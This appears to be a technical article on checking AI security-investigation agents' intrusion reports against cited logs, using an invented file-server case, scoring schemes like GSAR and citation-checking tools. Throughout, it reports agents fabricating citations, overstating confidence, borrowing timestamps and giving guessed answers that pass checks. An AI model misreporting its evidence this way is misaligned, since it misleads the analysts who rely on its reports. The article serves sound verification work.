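# Checking AI-Generated Intrusion Findings Against Cited Evidence and Reproducible Queries

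## What an investigation agent reports and what checking it involves

An investigation agent is a language model that uses software tools to search an organisation's security data over several steps, then reports its conclusions. Organisations use these agents to investigate suspected break-ins, which human analysts used to do by hand. The report reads equally well whether it is right, partly right or invented. Checking it means going back to the stored data to find the evidence for each statement, then deciding whether that evidence supports the conclusion.

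The work belongs to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. The team works mostly from logs. Computers, firewalls and applications log events as they happen, such as an account logging on, a program starting or a machine opening a connection, and each stored entry is a log record. One record is rarely enough to establish what happened. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test built on simulated intrusions, gives the example of a record of a new file that identifies the file's creator only by a process number. A separate record links that number to a program, so an analyst needs both to know which program made the file. In the benchmark's data, 70.1% of the attacker's actions took at least two records to establish.

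Logs flow into a SIEM (security information and event management system), a searchable store that also runs detection rules on them and raises an alert when a rule matches. Most alerts do not turn out to be attacks, because rule writers aim for broad coverage and plenty of legitimate activity looks suspicious out of context. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) reports tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction lead to a confirmed compromise. Triage, the first step, is to close each alert or escalate it to a more experienced analyst. Escalating an alert needlessly wastes that analyst's time, but closing one wrongly is worse because it may never be reviewed again and the attack continues.

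### How an agent investigates

An agent works in a loop. It forms a question, writes a query, reads the result, and then either asks another question or stops and reports its findings. A tool call is a single request to a query engine or forensic program, together with its result.

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026), in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and then built an agent to take over the routine they had learned there. One real alert concerned an internal machine that was contacting a suspected attacker's server. The agent did the following:

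1. It pulled the network logs for the two addresses.
2. It looked up the destination on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from dozens of security vendors.
3. It searched a second log store for the machine's internal address.
4. It used the network's address-assignment records to find the machine's name.
5. It looked up the machine's owner in the organisation's directory.
6. It reported that the machine was likely compromised and recommended containing it.

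This is roughly what a competent junior analyst would do, but the report described the destination as a "confirmed" attack server when 17 of VirusTotal's 95 engines had flagged the domain and none had flagged the address itself. A careful reviewer would probably want a softer word. The agent cut handling time by about 40% over eight tickets, though the people who built it did the timing.

Other designs use different versions of the loop. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), one model plans the search, picks from four prepared queries, chooses search keywords and can complete a database query of its own. A second model gives a verdict, which the first receives as input for another round. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a system in production that queries logs repeatedly and drops branches that look irrelevant.

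Some agents use forensic programs instead of a SIEM. Protocol SIFT, which Rob T. Lee describes in *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, connects a language model to more than 200 such programs, so that the model directs the work while established tools produce the evidence. Lee concedes that the model may still guess or overstate its confidence, so the investigator has to compare its summary with the raw output. SANS, the security training institute behind the project, says that nobody has validated Protocol SIFT for forensic soundness and that it is not admissible in court, although Lee's article advertises "court-admissible evidence".

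### Use and reliability in 2026

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) surveyed 536 IT and security professionals. Active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78%, and incident investigation was the most common use, at 47%. But only 27% of those using AI called their deployment mature production. A separate SANS survey (2026), with 444 responses, found AI or machine-learning tools in 79% of SOCs but a defined workflow for them in only 36%.

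Reported problems with AI security tools have grown along with their use. In Bromiley's survey, 63% of respondents saw significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% the year before. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past twelve months, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times. Nearly half (49%) would trust AI to classify threats without human involvement, but only 30% would trust it to confirm that a threat is real, which is the judgement an investigation report is meant to provide. Bromiley told Help Net Security, in *The best defense against AI attacks*, that he favours "verifying in proportion to what being wrong costs you".

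The adoption figures are probably high for the industry as a whole, because every respondent's organisation already uses AI or plans to. The announcement from SANS (2026) lists fourteen sponsors, most of them security or software vendors. "AI" here covers far more than investigation agents, and respondents could count only the errors they noticed.

### An invented case: the file server FS-07

The following case is invented. An agent investigates an alert about FS-07, a company's file server, and reports six claims:

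1. The account svc-backup logged on to FS-07 at 02:14:07 UTC from 10.4.8.22.
2. That session started PowerShell, the Windows command and scripting tool.
3. 1.8 GB went to 203.0.113.10, an address outside the company.
4. No other host contacted that address.
5. The traffic was theft of backups.
6. Someone stole the password by phishing.

These claims need very different evidence, though they sound about equally solid when written together as a paragraph. A single logon record could establish claim 1. Claim 2 needs a record of PowerShell starting and evidence tying it to that session, since several people and programs may be active on a server at once. Claim 3 needs network records with byte counts, perhaps summed over many connections. No record can show claim 4 directly. It rests on a search that returned no results, so it depends on whether the search included data from the other hosts.

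Claim 5 is an interpretation. The account's name suggests that backup software uses it, and backup software routinely moves large files at two in the morning. Claim 6 has no supporting evidence. The agent retrieved no email, no record of a visit to a fake login page and no sign of how anyone obtained the password. The only basis for the claim is that phishing is a common way to steal passwords.

### Four ways a report can fail

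A citation points from a claim to the record or tool call that supposedly supports it, which gives the reviewer somewhere to start but doesn't prove the claim. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) notes that tracing a phone report to a genuine artifact doesn't establish whether each statement is supported, contradicted or overstated. Four different things can be wrong with a cited claim, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

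The cited evidence may not exist. An agent may give a record number that appears in no log, or describe the output of a query it never ran. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 25 practice incidents and found that some fabricated answers with no evidence. Fabrication was among the top three causes of failure for two of the Llama models and for OpenAI's o3-mini, but not for GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the strongest models in the test, which are now more than a year old. Plain fabrication has probably become rarer, but it may still occur in models where it isn't a leading cause of failure. In the FS-07 case, an example would be a logon record cited for claim 1 that nobody can find in the SIEM. This is the easiest failure to catch, because a program can look up a record number.

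The cited evidence may exist but not match the claim. Wang and colleagues found a report of network traffic every ten minutes that cited two connections almost 75 minutes apart. Another report cited endpoint and domain-lookup records as evidence of periodic encrypted connections. The records in both cases were genuine, so both reports would have passed a check that only confirmed the records existed. For claim 1, the equivalent would be a real record of a logon attempt that failed or came from a different address. A person or program has to open the record and compare its fields with the claim.

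Evidence may match the agent's description without justifying its conclusion. In another of the reports that Wang and colleagues reviewed, a local command had used curl, a program for fetching web addresses, to contact a metadata address. The agent reported server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider tricks a server into sending requests on the outsider's behalf, but nothing in the record indicated that an outsider was involved. Claim 5 could be wrong in the same way. The logs may account for the full 1.8 GB, but the transfer could still be a scheduled off-site backup. To catch such an error, a reviewer needs to know what else could have produced the same records.

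Finally, the agent may never have looked for the decisive evidence. This failure can closely resemble the previous one, as in a ticket that Banstola and colleagues describe. An alert flagged a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The agent had a genuine signature match and genuine VirusTotal detections, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the host. An analyst then told it to examine the traffic itself, which it could have done earlier with one query. The request was for an ordinary image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

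Tsegai and colleagues measured something similar at scale, giving agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, and a live SIEM to search. The agents used five ways of organising the work, and each closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts as harmless. Of the 602 wrong closures across all five, 211 came after investigations that had retrieved no records. The common step-by-step loop closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, against 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The model was GPT-4.1, which is now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. But the model was only part of the problem, because another agent the researchers built on it missed 3.1% of attack alerts. That agent had to find positive evidence of harmlessness, or finish a thorough enough search, before it could close an alert.

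This last failure is hard to see from the report because there is no citation to open. A reviewer of the FS-07 report has to think of the backup schedule unprompted, then find out whether the agent consulted it. Sometimes the decisive record is missing altogether. *SherAgent* lists missing log data among the main causes of failed investigations, but also reports that its system could reconstruct chains of events broken by such gaps.

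### Correct and supported

Suppose the company finds the phishing email a month later. Claim 6 was correct, but it was unsupported when the agent wrote it, because a claim is supported only if the evidence given to the reviewer establishes it. The agent should have abstained and reported that the available evidence did not show how anyone obtained the password. The distinction matters because the password could have come from a script on a shared drive. A company that believed claim 6 would then have searched its mailboxes and left the script in place.

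Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, measured how often a model's answers are correct but unsupported by the evidence available to it. They used saved runs of agents that handled payments in a simulated bank and labelled the inputs they relied on with tags such as in-3. A second model then had to say which stored record each tag referred to. In 28 cases the answer depended on a table linking tags to records, and the researchers withheld the table, so the justified response was to abstain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a source in 26 of the 28 cases. Of these guesses, 22 were right, and an ordinary accuracy score would have given them full credit. With the table restored, the model gave supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases. The paper describes one case in which the model gave the same answer with and without the table, although the evidence supported that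 answer only when the table was available.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) reports a similar result from small artificial puzzles, each missing one value that affected the answer. In 21 of 64 cases, the model Qwen3-32B gave a definite answer without looking the value up, although one tool call would have supplied it. Eleven answers were right by luck and ten were wrong. When a controlling program forced the lookup, the model corrected all ten and kept the other eleven, which now had support. In a related test, a second model, Gemma 4, made the lookup all 512 times, so the rate does not carry over to security work. But a security reviewer without an answer key can use the same check, because the controlling program only had to detect that the visible evidence left the question open.

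An agent can also find good evidence and then fail to cite it. Across the eleven models that Wang and colleagues tested, searches returned enough evidence for 44.3% of the attacker's recoverable actions (those that the available logs could establish), while the citations in the final reports were enough for only 25.0%. In one run, a single search returned complete evidence for five actions, but the report's citations were inadequate for all five. A reviewer who followed only the citations would have had to treat those actions as unsupported, even though the saved tool calls contained the evidence.

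## Splitting a report into claims and deciding which to check first

The six claims about FS-07 would not normally reach a reviewer as a list. The agent would write something like this:

> An attacker logged on to FS-07 as svc-backup at 02:14:07 UTC from 10.4.8.22, then used PowerShell to send 1.8 GB to 203.0.113.10, an address that no other host contacted, in order to steal the company's backups. The attacker had got the password by phishing.

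A reviewer who checks this paragraph as a whole will probably find the logon record, see that the details match and accept the rest without checking it. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model also tends to accept a multi-part statement on evidence for only part of it when the statement isn't split properly.

To split the paragraph, the reviewer lists each claim in it that could be false even if the rest were true. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "that session" becomes "the session that svc-backup opened at 02:14:07". The reviewer then compares the list with the original to find any omissions.

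The six claims cover PowerShell starting and 1.8 GB leaving, but they omit that PowerShell sent the data, which the paragraph implies with the word "used". That is a seventh claim and needs its own evidence, such as a network record that names the program that made the connection. The word "attacker" also assumes claim 5 before the report has offered any evidence for it.

Splitting can go too far. Claim 1 contains an account, a machine, a time and an address, but there is little point in separating them because one record settles all four. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* divided six phone reports into 612 claims, and split a compound statement only when the parts kept their meaning and context. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of checking AI-written research reports, doesn't split sentences at all, and fails the whole sentence if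 any part fails. That avoids bad splits, but it doesn't show the reviewer which part to correct.

### Words that join claims

Joining words deserve particular attention because they often carry a claim of their own.

The word "then" in a report gives an order and usually hints at a cause, so a reviewer should keep "the logon came before the transfer" as a separate claim. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took accurate summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the same events in a misleading order. FactScore, a method that splits a text into single facts and checks each one separately, scored 50.45 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o mini scored 64.23 when judging each text whole. These are old models, but a newer one would not improve FactScore's result, because every single fact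 was true and the method had discarded the order.

The word "using" links a tool to a result, as with PowerShell. The phrase "in order to" attributes an intention, which log records almost never show. The Android study makes the same point about phones, where files, timestamps and identifiers do not by themselves establish who acted or why.

"Indicates" is perhaps the word security reports most often use to connect an observation to an interpretation. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* prints a model's verdict that a count of 286 failed logons for one user, all from 127.0.0.1, "indicates high-volume, focused brute-force activity" (repeated password guessing). A query can check the count. But 127.0.0.1 is the address a computer uses for itself, so a local program retrying an old password could leave the same records. The verdict included a confidence of 0.9 and a recommendation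 to reset the account's password immediately.

Sentences like these are common because a report has to explain events as well as list them, and it is natural to put the explanation beside the facts. That makes the explanation look better supported than it is, especially when a single citation follows the whole sentence.

### Six kinds of claim

Each claim in the FS-07 case needs a different kind of check. The times below are rough estimates for an analyst who knows the systems and has access to the logs.

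| Claim | Kind | Check | Likely time | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. svc-backup logged on at 02:14:07 from 10.4.8.22 | Value in one record | Open the record and compare its fields, including whether the logon succeeded | 1 minute | The company disables the wrong account |
| 2. That session started PowerShell | Relation between records | Match the session identifier in the logon record with the one in the process record | 2–5 minutes | The team studies the wrong session |
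| 3. 1.8 GB went to 203.0.113.10 | Total from a query | Rerun the query and check its period, direction and units | 5–10 minutes | The company misreports the size of the loss |
| 4. No other host contacted that address | Absence | Find out whether the search covered every host for the whole period | 15–60 minutes | Other compromised machines stay connected |
| 5. The traffic was theft of backups | Interpretation | Look for other explanations, starting with the backup schedule | 30 minutes to several hours | The company shuts down a working server, or leaves a thief inside |
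| 6. Someone stole the password by phishing | Attribution of cause or intent | Search mail, web and logon records, and consider other ways to get the password | Hours or days, perhaps without an answer | The real way in stays open |

Claims about values, relations and totals are easy to check because the reviewer can tell from the claim where to look, and what they find there settles it. Two reviewers with the same data should get the same result. These checks still require some care. Windows, for example, reuses session identifiers after a restart, so a match counts only if both records come from the same machine, with no restart between them.

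A claim that nothing was found takes longer to check, because the reviewer has to examine the search (see "Checking claims that nothing was found"). For an interpretation, the reviewer has to compare other explanations, and the decisive information may not be in any log. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study by researchers who worked inside a security operations centre, found that analysts gathered evidence from several systems but still relied on knowledge of the organisation to make their final decision. In the FS-07 case, the person who runs the backups may know things that aren't recorded in the SIEM.

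Causes are even harder to check. *SoK* (2026), a review of how intrusion detection systems reason about time, points out that the "root cause" these systems report is the start of a chain of dependent events. Finding that start doesn't show that the intrusion would not have happened without it. Following the FS-07 records backwards leads to 10.4.8.22, where the trail starts, but doesn't show how anyone got the password.

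Published checking times are for other kinds of material, but they vary about as widely. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 members of the public to check answers that a model had supposedly extracted from short science articles. They took 46 seconds per answer with the full article and 33 seconds with three retrieved passages. Accuracy was lower for lists and summaries than for single facts such as a location. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checking a data-driven article each reached about six verdicts in 24 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. Huang and colleagues say one difficult claim in a research report can take up to several hours to check.

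Spending more time on claims does not always produce agreement, either. In the Android study, two rounds of human labelling agreed on only 494 of the 612 claims, even though the evidence was fixed and the rules were written down. The other 118 went to a dispute procedure.

### GSAR: sorting and scoring claims automatically

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a simple way to automate this sorting, in which a program compares exact values with the source and a separate model judges interpretive claims. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) also turns the sorted claims into a score that determines what happens to the report. Kamelhar built GSAR for agents that diagnose system faults such as an overloaded server, not for intrusions, where somebody may be trying to mislead the investigator.

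A claim in GSAR consists of its text, its evidence type and references to the evidence, which can be tool outputs, fields of the original alert or earlier claims. Each of the eight evidence types has a weight for how strong that evidence usually is. The default weights are 1.00 for a direct match with a tool's output, 0.95 for specific data, 0.85 for a complementary finding, 0.70 for negative evidence (something a search did not find) and 0.60 for an inference. Alert fields, syntheses of several results and general domain knowledge have default weights between 0.60 and 0.90.

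A judge, which is itself a language model, then puts each claim into one of four groups:

- **Grounded:** the evidence supports the claim.
- **Ungrounded:** the evidence does not support it.
- **Contradicted:** the evidence conflicts with it.
- **Complementary:** the claim offers another valid perspective without repeating or contradicting the others.

Let G, U, X and K be the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims. The score is

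S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

where ρ, the contradiction penalty, is 0.5 by default. At 0.80 or above, the system releases the report unchanged. Between 0.65 and 0.80, a model rewrites the summary from the same evidence. Below 0.65, the agents investigate again, at most twice by default, after which the system releases the report with a warning that it is degraded.

The judge can also abstain if the input is malformed or there is too little evidence. GSAR then sends the agents back to collect more evidence. The abstention applies to the whole report, so a single claim that the evidence doesn't settle counts as ungrounded.

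Kamelhar's worked example has five claims about a busy server. Two are grounded: processor use reached 97% (1.00) and the request rate dropped (0.95). The claim of a runaway background job is an ungrounded inference (0.60), and the claim of a regional network problem is a complementary finding (0.85). The fifth claim, that the overload was brief, is an inference that a later log contradicts (0.60). The score is 2.80 / 3.70, or about 0.757, so the system rewrites the summary.

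With ρ at 0.5, a claim that the evidence contradicts lowers the report's score half as much as one that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, which seems backwards for a security report. If the fifth claim had merely lacked support, with no log contradicting it, the score would have been 2.80 / 4.00, or 0.70.

Applying GSAR to FS-07 exposes two more problems. Suppose the judge accepts claims 1 to 3 as tool matches and claim 4 as negative evidence, and marks claims 5 and 6 as ungrounded inferences. The score is then 3.70 / 4.90, or 0.755, which reasonably triggers a rewrite. But if the agent adds two true but irrelevant tool matches, such as the server's Windows version and its last restart, the score rises to 0.826 and the report goes out unchanged, even though its verdict is no better supported.

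The complementary group also works badly for intrusion findings. If the original report adds that the transfer may have been a scheduled backup, the judge could label this complementary, and the score would rise from 0.755 to 0.791. Crediting two causes makes sense in fault diagnosis, because a server can be slow for two reasons at once. But theft and a routine backup are competing explanations of the same 1.8 GB, so a plausible backup explanation should make the reviewer trust the verdict less.

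### What the GSAR experiments found

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a public set of short claims that people labeled as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to judge from it. On 1,000 single claims, the judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models) classified 31% to 37% of the refuted claims as contradicted.

In a smaller comparison on 200 claims, GSAR with GPT-5.4 caught 24% of contradictions. RAGAS, an older method that scores how much of an answer its sources support, caught 63% with the same model. HHEM, a classifier trained on FEVER, caught all of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GSAR, because the judge put some refuted claims in the ungrounded group, where they still lower the score. But a reviewer can't rely on the contradicted group to include every claim the evidence refutes.

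A harder test used summaries from a model that was told to put at least one confident claim beyond the evidence in each. If the model followed that instruction, every summary needed correction. GSAR released 11.7% of 1,000 such summaries unchanged with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge, and 63.1% with GPT-5.4.

Kamelhar also removed parts of GSAR one at a time. In the runs of 1,000 flawed summaries, using equal weights lowered the average score by 0.04 to 0.08, and dropping the contradiction penalty raised it by about 0.02 to 0.04. Without the complementary group, the share of summaries that GPT-5.4 released fell by 26.1 percentage points. Without the rewriting step, the system would have ordered 283 to 455 more investigations per 1,000 summaries. These results show that each part affects the outcome and that the rewriting step could save money, but they don't show that the scores are right. For instance,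 dropping the penalty can only raise a score, because it makes the denominator smaller.

The best evidence on that question comes from comparing GSAR's scores with grades from a separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, on two samples of 50. The correlation was +0.53 for single claims and −0.24 for flawed summaries (95% interval −0.49 to +0.02), so a high score did not mean the summary was faithful. Kamelhar attributes part of this difference to GPT-5.4 giving credit for statements such as "the passages do not mention X" in summaries that also contained inventions. No human graded the results, and Kamelhar leaves tests on real incident data to future work.

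### When a model does both the splitting and the judging

GSAR relies on the judge to split claims properly, and Kamelhar acknowledges that the four groups don't work for a claim that mixes observation with inference. Suppose the judge in the FS-07 example leaves claims 3 and 5 together as "1.8 GB of stolen backups went to 203.0.113.10", finds the network records and marks the whole claim as a grounded tool match. Only claim 6 is then ungrounded, so the score rises from 0.755 to 3.70 / 4.30, or 0.860, and the accusation of theft is counted as an observation.

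Good splitting doesn't guarantee good judging. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and asked the model Qwen3-14B to judge the original rumours. They measured accuracy with F1, where 1 is perfect:

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
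| The parts, each with all the evidence and a correct verdict | 0.587 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence and a correct verdict | 0.627 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence but no verdict | 0.549 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence and Qwen's own verdict | 0.596 |
| The parts, each with all the evidence and Qwen's own verdict | 0.434 |

The setup with the worst result is the one most like giving a model a report and a pile of logs. Splitting gave a clear benefit only when each part had its own evidence and a correct verdict. Akhter and colleagues also argue that abstaining does less harm downstream than giving a wrong verdict. A weaker labeller that abstained on 35% of the parts led to almost the same final F1 as Qwen, which abstained on 16% (0.584 against 0.596). The results varied a lot between runs, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

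Kamelhar recommends using a different model as judge. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis, used one because models may prefer their own output. But a second model can also fail, sometimes without anyone noticing. During Kamelhar's tests, four runs lost access to their judge models and fell back on a fixed set of rules. If nobody had inspected the saved output, the results would have looked like agreement between independent judges.

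People also make mistakes when they check claims. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from reports in their own fields, including some hidden claims with known answers. Working unaided, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which models challenged the existing labels with evidence and the specialists settled the disputes. Specialists seem to find it easier to decide between two arguments than to find every flaw alone.

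How the model presents its argument matters, though. Irons and colleagues asked a model to justify each answer and gave its explanations to one group. That group accepted 86.5% of the answers, when about 70% were correct, and missed more errors than the groups that read the source text. A model's arguments against a finding are therefore probably more useful to a reviewer than its arguments for it.

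A quick way to test the model's splitting is to split the sentence that contains the verdict by hand and compare the result with the model's list. If the model has dropped a "using" phrase or merged a fact with its interpretation, the reviewer needs to check the rest of the list the same way.

### What to check first

Checking a few claims at random works poorly when errors are rare. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate the chance that a bad report passes such a check. If f of its n claims are bad and the reviewer checks b at random, the chance of missing all the bad ones is

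C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. With two bad claims and five checks, a report of ten claims passes 22% of the time and a report of eighty passes 88% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking a report equally likely to be good or bad should be 82% confident in the short report after a pass, but only 53% confident in the long one. Reaching 80% for the long report would take 40 checks. Extra true details therefore make a bad report harder to catch, just as they raised the GSAR score.

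These figures assume that the reviewer never misjudges a claim and that all errors matter equally. In a security report, some errors matter more than others, so a reviewer can do better by choosing which claims to check first. Human fact-checkers already do this, according to *Attacks by Content* (2025), for example by starting with the most harmful claims. Huang and colleagues also picked claims for their specialists by importance and risk.

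The reviewer of a security report asks what would change if each claim were false, and first checks the claims that would change the verdict or an action that is expensive or hard to undo. Among claims of similar importance, the reviewer starts with the quickest to check, because one failure may make the slower checks unnecessary.

Suppose the FS-07 report recommends disconnecting the server and disabling svc-backup, and the reviewer has twenty minutes:

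1. Claim 5 comes first, since both actions depend on it. Twenty minutes won't prove theft, but it may be enough to rule it out. The reviewer asks the backup administrator whether a job was due at that hour and whether the company uses 203.0.113.10 for storage.
2. While waiting for a reply, the reviewer checks claims 1 and 3. If claim 3 is wrong, there may be no large transfer to explain. If claim 1 is wrong, the company may be about to disable the wrong account.
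3. Claim 4 is next, because it determines whether disconnecting one server is enough. There is probably time only to see which hosts the search covered.
4. Claim 2 and the hidden claim that PowerShell sent the data can wait. They matter for the clean-up, but neither would change tonight's decision.
5. Claim 6 needs no investigation yet. The agent cited nothing for it, so the reviewer replaces it with an abstention.

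The order of checking depends on the proposed action. If the report had recommended resetting every employee's password because of phishing, claim 6 would have been checked first. If the agent had dismissed the alert as a routine backup, the first claim to check would have been that a backup was running. Tsegai and colleagues have a reviewing model make much the same check on dismissals.

Errors in low-priority claims will still get through, so the reviewer should mark those claims as unchecked in the report. Otherwise, someone cleaning up the server next week may take claim 2 as established and spend a day looking for a script that never ran.

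## Citing exact log records and checking the citations automatically

A program can look up every citation in a report within seconds, while a reviewer with twenty minutes has to leave some claims unchecked. The usefulness of the automatic check depends on what the program compares. It may confirm only that the agent ran the cited search, that some quoted words occur in the evidence, or that one field of one record holds the claimed value. A program can check more of a claim when the citation is more precise.

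### Checking that the cited tool call exists

The weakest useful check compares a citation with the agent's own log. The open-source investigation agent *mulder*, which won a SANS hackathon in 2026, saves every tool call in an append-only log, where entries can be added but old ones are never changed. Each entry has an identifier and a hash of the call's output, a short code that changes if the output changes. The agent has to list the identifiers of the tool calls behind each finding it submits, and a server rejects any finding that cites a call that isn't in the log. Ordinary code runs this check, so the language model can't skip it.

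Checking citations against the log catches outright fabrication. In one case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, a 2026 study of agents that write research reports, an agent named a page on Volkswagen's website as its "primary source" and gave six exact ratings for the company. The run's log shows that the agent never fetched that page. It had tried two similar addresses a total of 25 times, without success. Someone skimming the references would have seen a plausible address on the right website, but a program comparing it with the log would have rejected it.

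*mulder* prevents an agent from submitting a finding that cites a made-up identifier (its documentation calls findings with fabricated citations "structurally impossible to submit"), but the agent can still cite a real search and misreport what it returned. *Executive Summary*, a report the agent produced on a practice case, has 17 findings drawn from 430 tool calls. Five of the findings cite the same call, which retrieved the results of a memory scan for patterns typical of malware. The citation gives only the call's identifier, so a reviewer has to find the relevant lines in the output. One text source in the case has 937,655 lines.

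The server also checks that timestamps follow the ISO 8601 format and blanks any that appear fabricated. In the practice case, four findings about patterns in a workstation's memory carry the time 22:42:14 on 18 September 2020, but the scan results give positions in memory and no times. According to the same report, 22:42:14 is when an administrator account logged on to the server that manages the network's accounts. None of the four findings cites a search of that server's log.

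The borrowed timestamp matters because, according to the report, the attacker stole passwords from the workstation and then used them to log on to the server. The password theft is one of the four findings, so the timeline puts it at the same second as the first logon. The memory scan cannot show which came first. The finding passed the check because every identifier was genuine and every timestamp was well formed.

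### Checking that quoted text occurs in the evidence

A citation can also include a quotation that a program can look up. *Holmes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker sends a server so much traffic that it can't respond to its users. When traffic jumps, conventional software samples packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and produces a short text called the Evidence Pack, which contains readable fragments of the packets and statistics about them. The model then names the type of attack and lists its evidence. Under the Quote Rule, each item of evidence must include at least one string copied exactly from the Evidence Pack.

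A text search could enforce the rule that quotations be verbatim by rejecting any that were invented or altered. But in the system Chen and colleagues describe, the rule is an instruction in the prompt. The automatic validation they describe checks that the output has the right fields and types, but does not look up the quotations. Anyone judging a product that "requires verbatim quotes" should therefore ask whether any code checks them.

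Genuine evidence did not prevent wrong conclusions either. Chen and colleagues list ten incidents from a 15-minute replay of recorded and simulated attacks, and the model named the wrong type of attack in four of them. In one, about 97.7% of the packets were bare acknowledgements, the sign of an ACK flood, but the model reported a SYN flood, which consists of connection requests, with 0.95 confidence. In two other incidents, the Evidence Pack contained field names typical of Microsoft's SQL Server database, but the model identified the attack correctly in only one and gave the other a generic label.

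The model had only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers picked the ten incidents as representative, so four wrong verdicts in ten is not a general error rate. A text search would have passed all four as long as the model copied its quotations accurately, and this limitation applies to other systems too.

### Checking that the cited field holds the stated value

The strictest of these checks opens the cited record and compares it with the claim. An open-source program called *witness* does this for forensic agents. It first converts the output of forensic tools into separate records with named fields. The agent then has to attach bindings to each claim, each consisting of a record, a field and the value that the field should hold. When the agent submits a claim, the program does the following:

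1. It finds the record.
2. It confirms that the record has the named field.
3. It compares the value in the field with the value in the binding.
4. It confirms that the tool call that produced the record is in the log.
5. It confirms that nobody has altered the stored evidence.

If any step fails, the program saves the rejection and its reason, but not the finding. None of the steps uses a language model, and no setting lets an unverified finding through.

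The program *witness* targets simple copying errors. *find-evil*, by the program's developer, vinayvobbili, describes agents that read tool outputs of 50,000 lines and miscopy values, such as writing 185.220.101.50 instead of 185.220.101.5. In a demonstration using memory from a practice intrusion, *witness* rejects a claim that gives a process number as 1233 when the record has 1332. The claim cited a real tool call, so checking only the call's identifier would not have caught the error.

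The program allows some differences between a claimed value and the record. Windows ignores capitalization in file names, so the program accepts Sysmon64.exe where the record has sysmon64.exe, and adds a note. It also accepts the number 70 for a table cell that contains the text "70". But it rejects 417 where the cell contains 00417, because the zeros may be part of an account number. An earlier version read 007 as 7. The developer also found that the program accepted a claimed value of 1 for a true-or-false field, because Python treats true as equal to 1.

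Strict matching sometimes rejects claims that are probably right. The memory-analysis tool Volatility shortens long program names, so one record has subject_srv.ex. The checking program rejects subject_srv.exe because the last letter is a guess, though a safe one, and the agent has to resubmit the claim with the shortened name.

The larger burden is writing software that turns each kind of output into records. Any mistake in that software carries over into the later checks. If it puts the destination address in the source column, the comparison will confirm false claims and reject true ones. *witness* makes the operator declare the format of an imported table instead of guessing it, because a wrong guess could produce records that look plausible but have the wrong fields.

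Errors can also enter after the checks, when a model turns the approved findings into a readable summary. *witness* avoids this by producing the report with ordinary code that rereads each value from the stored records. A team that prefers a model-written summary can run the field comparison on the finished text, but must first split that text into claims again.

### Claim 1 with a wrong digit

Suppose the agent investigating FS-07 finds the correct logon record but gives the source address as 10.4.8.32 instead of 10.4.8.22. The agent did run the search it cites, so the tool-call check passes. A text search of the results may pass too, because a night of logons to a busy file server could easily include one from 10.4.8.32. The field comparison opens the cited record, finds 10.4.8.22 and rejects the claim. Without this comparison, the team might investigate the wrong computer.

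The table shows how the checks handle this error and some others in claim 1.

| What is wrong | Tool call exists | Text occurs in the results | Field holds the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never ran the search | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The address is 10.4.8.32, which is nowhere in the results | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The address is 10.4.8.32, which is in another record | Missed | Missed | Caught |
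| The address is 10.4.8.2, with the last digit missing | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The logon failed, and the agent didn't cite the field that shows this | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The record itself is false | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A simple text search misses the dropped digit because "10.4.8.2" is contained in "10.4.8.22". Searching for whole values would fix that.

A failed logon reported as a success is harder to catch, because a field comparison tests only the fields that the agent cited. Windows logs a successful logon as event 4624 and a failed one as event 4625, and both kinds of record can name the account and the address. An agent could correctly cite the account, address and time of a failed attempt, report that svc-backup logged on, and still pass every comparison.

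The remedy is to decide beforehand which fields each kind of claim must cite. A claim about a logon, for example, would be incomplete without the event number. *witness* has some rules like this, such as rejecting a claim that names a machine if no binding covers that machine.

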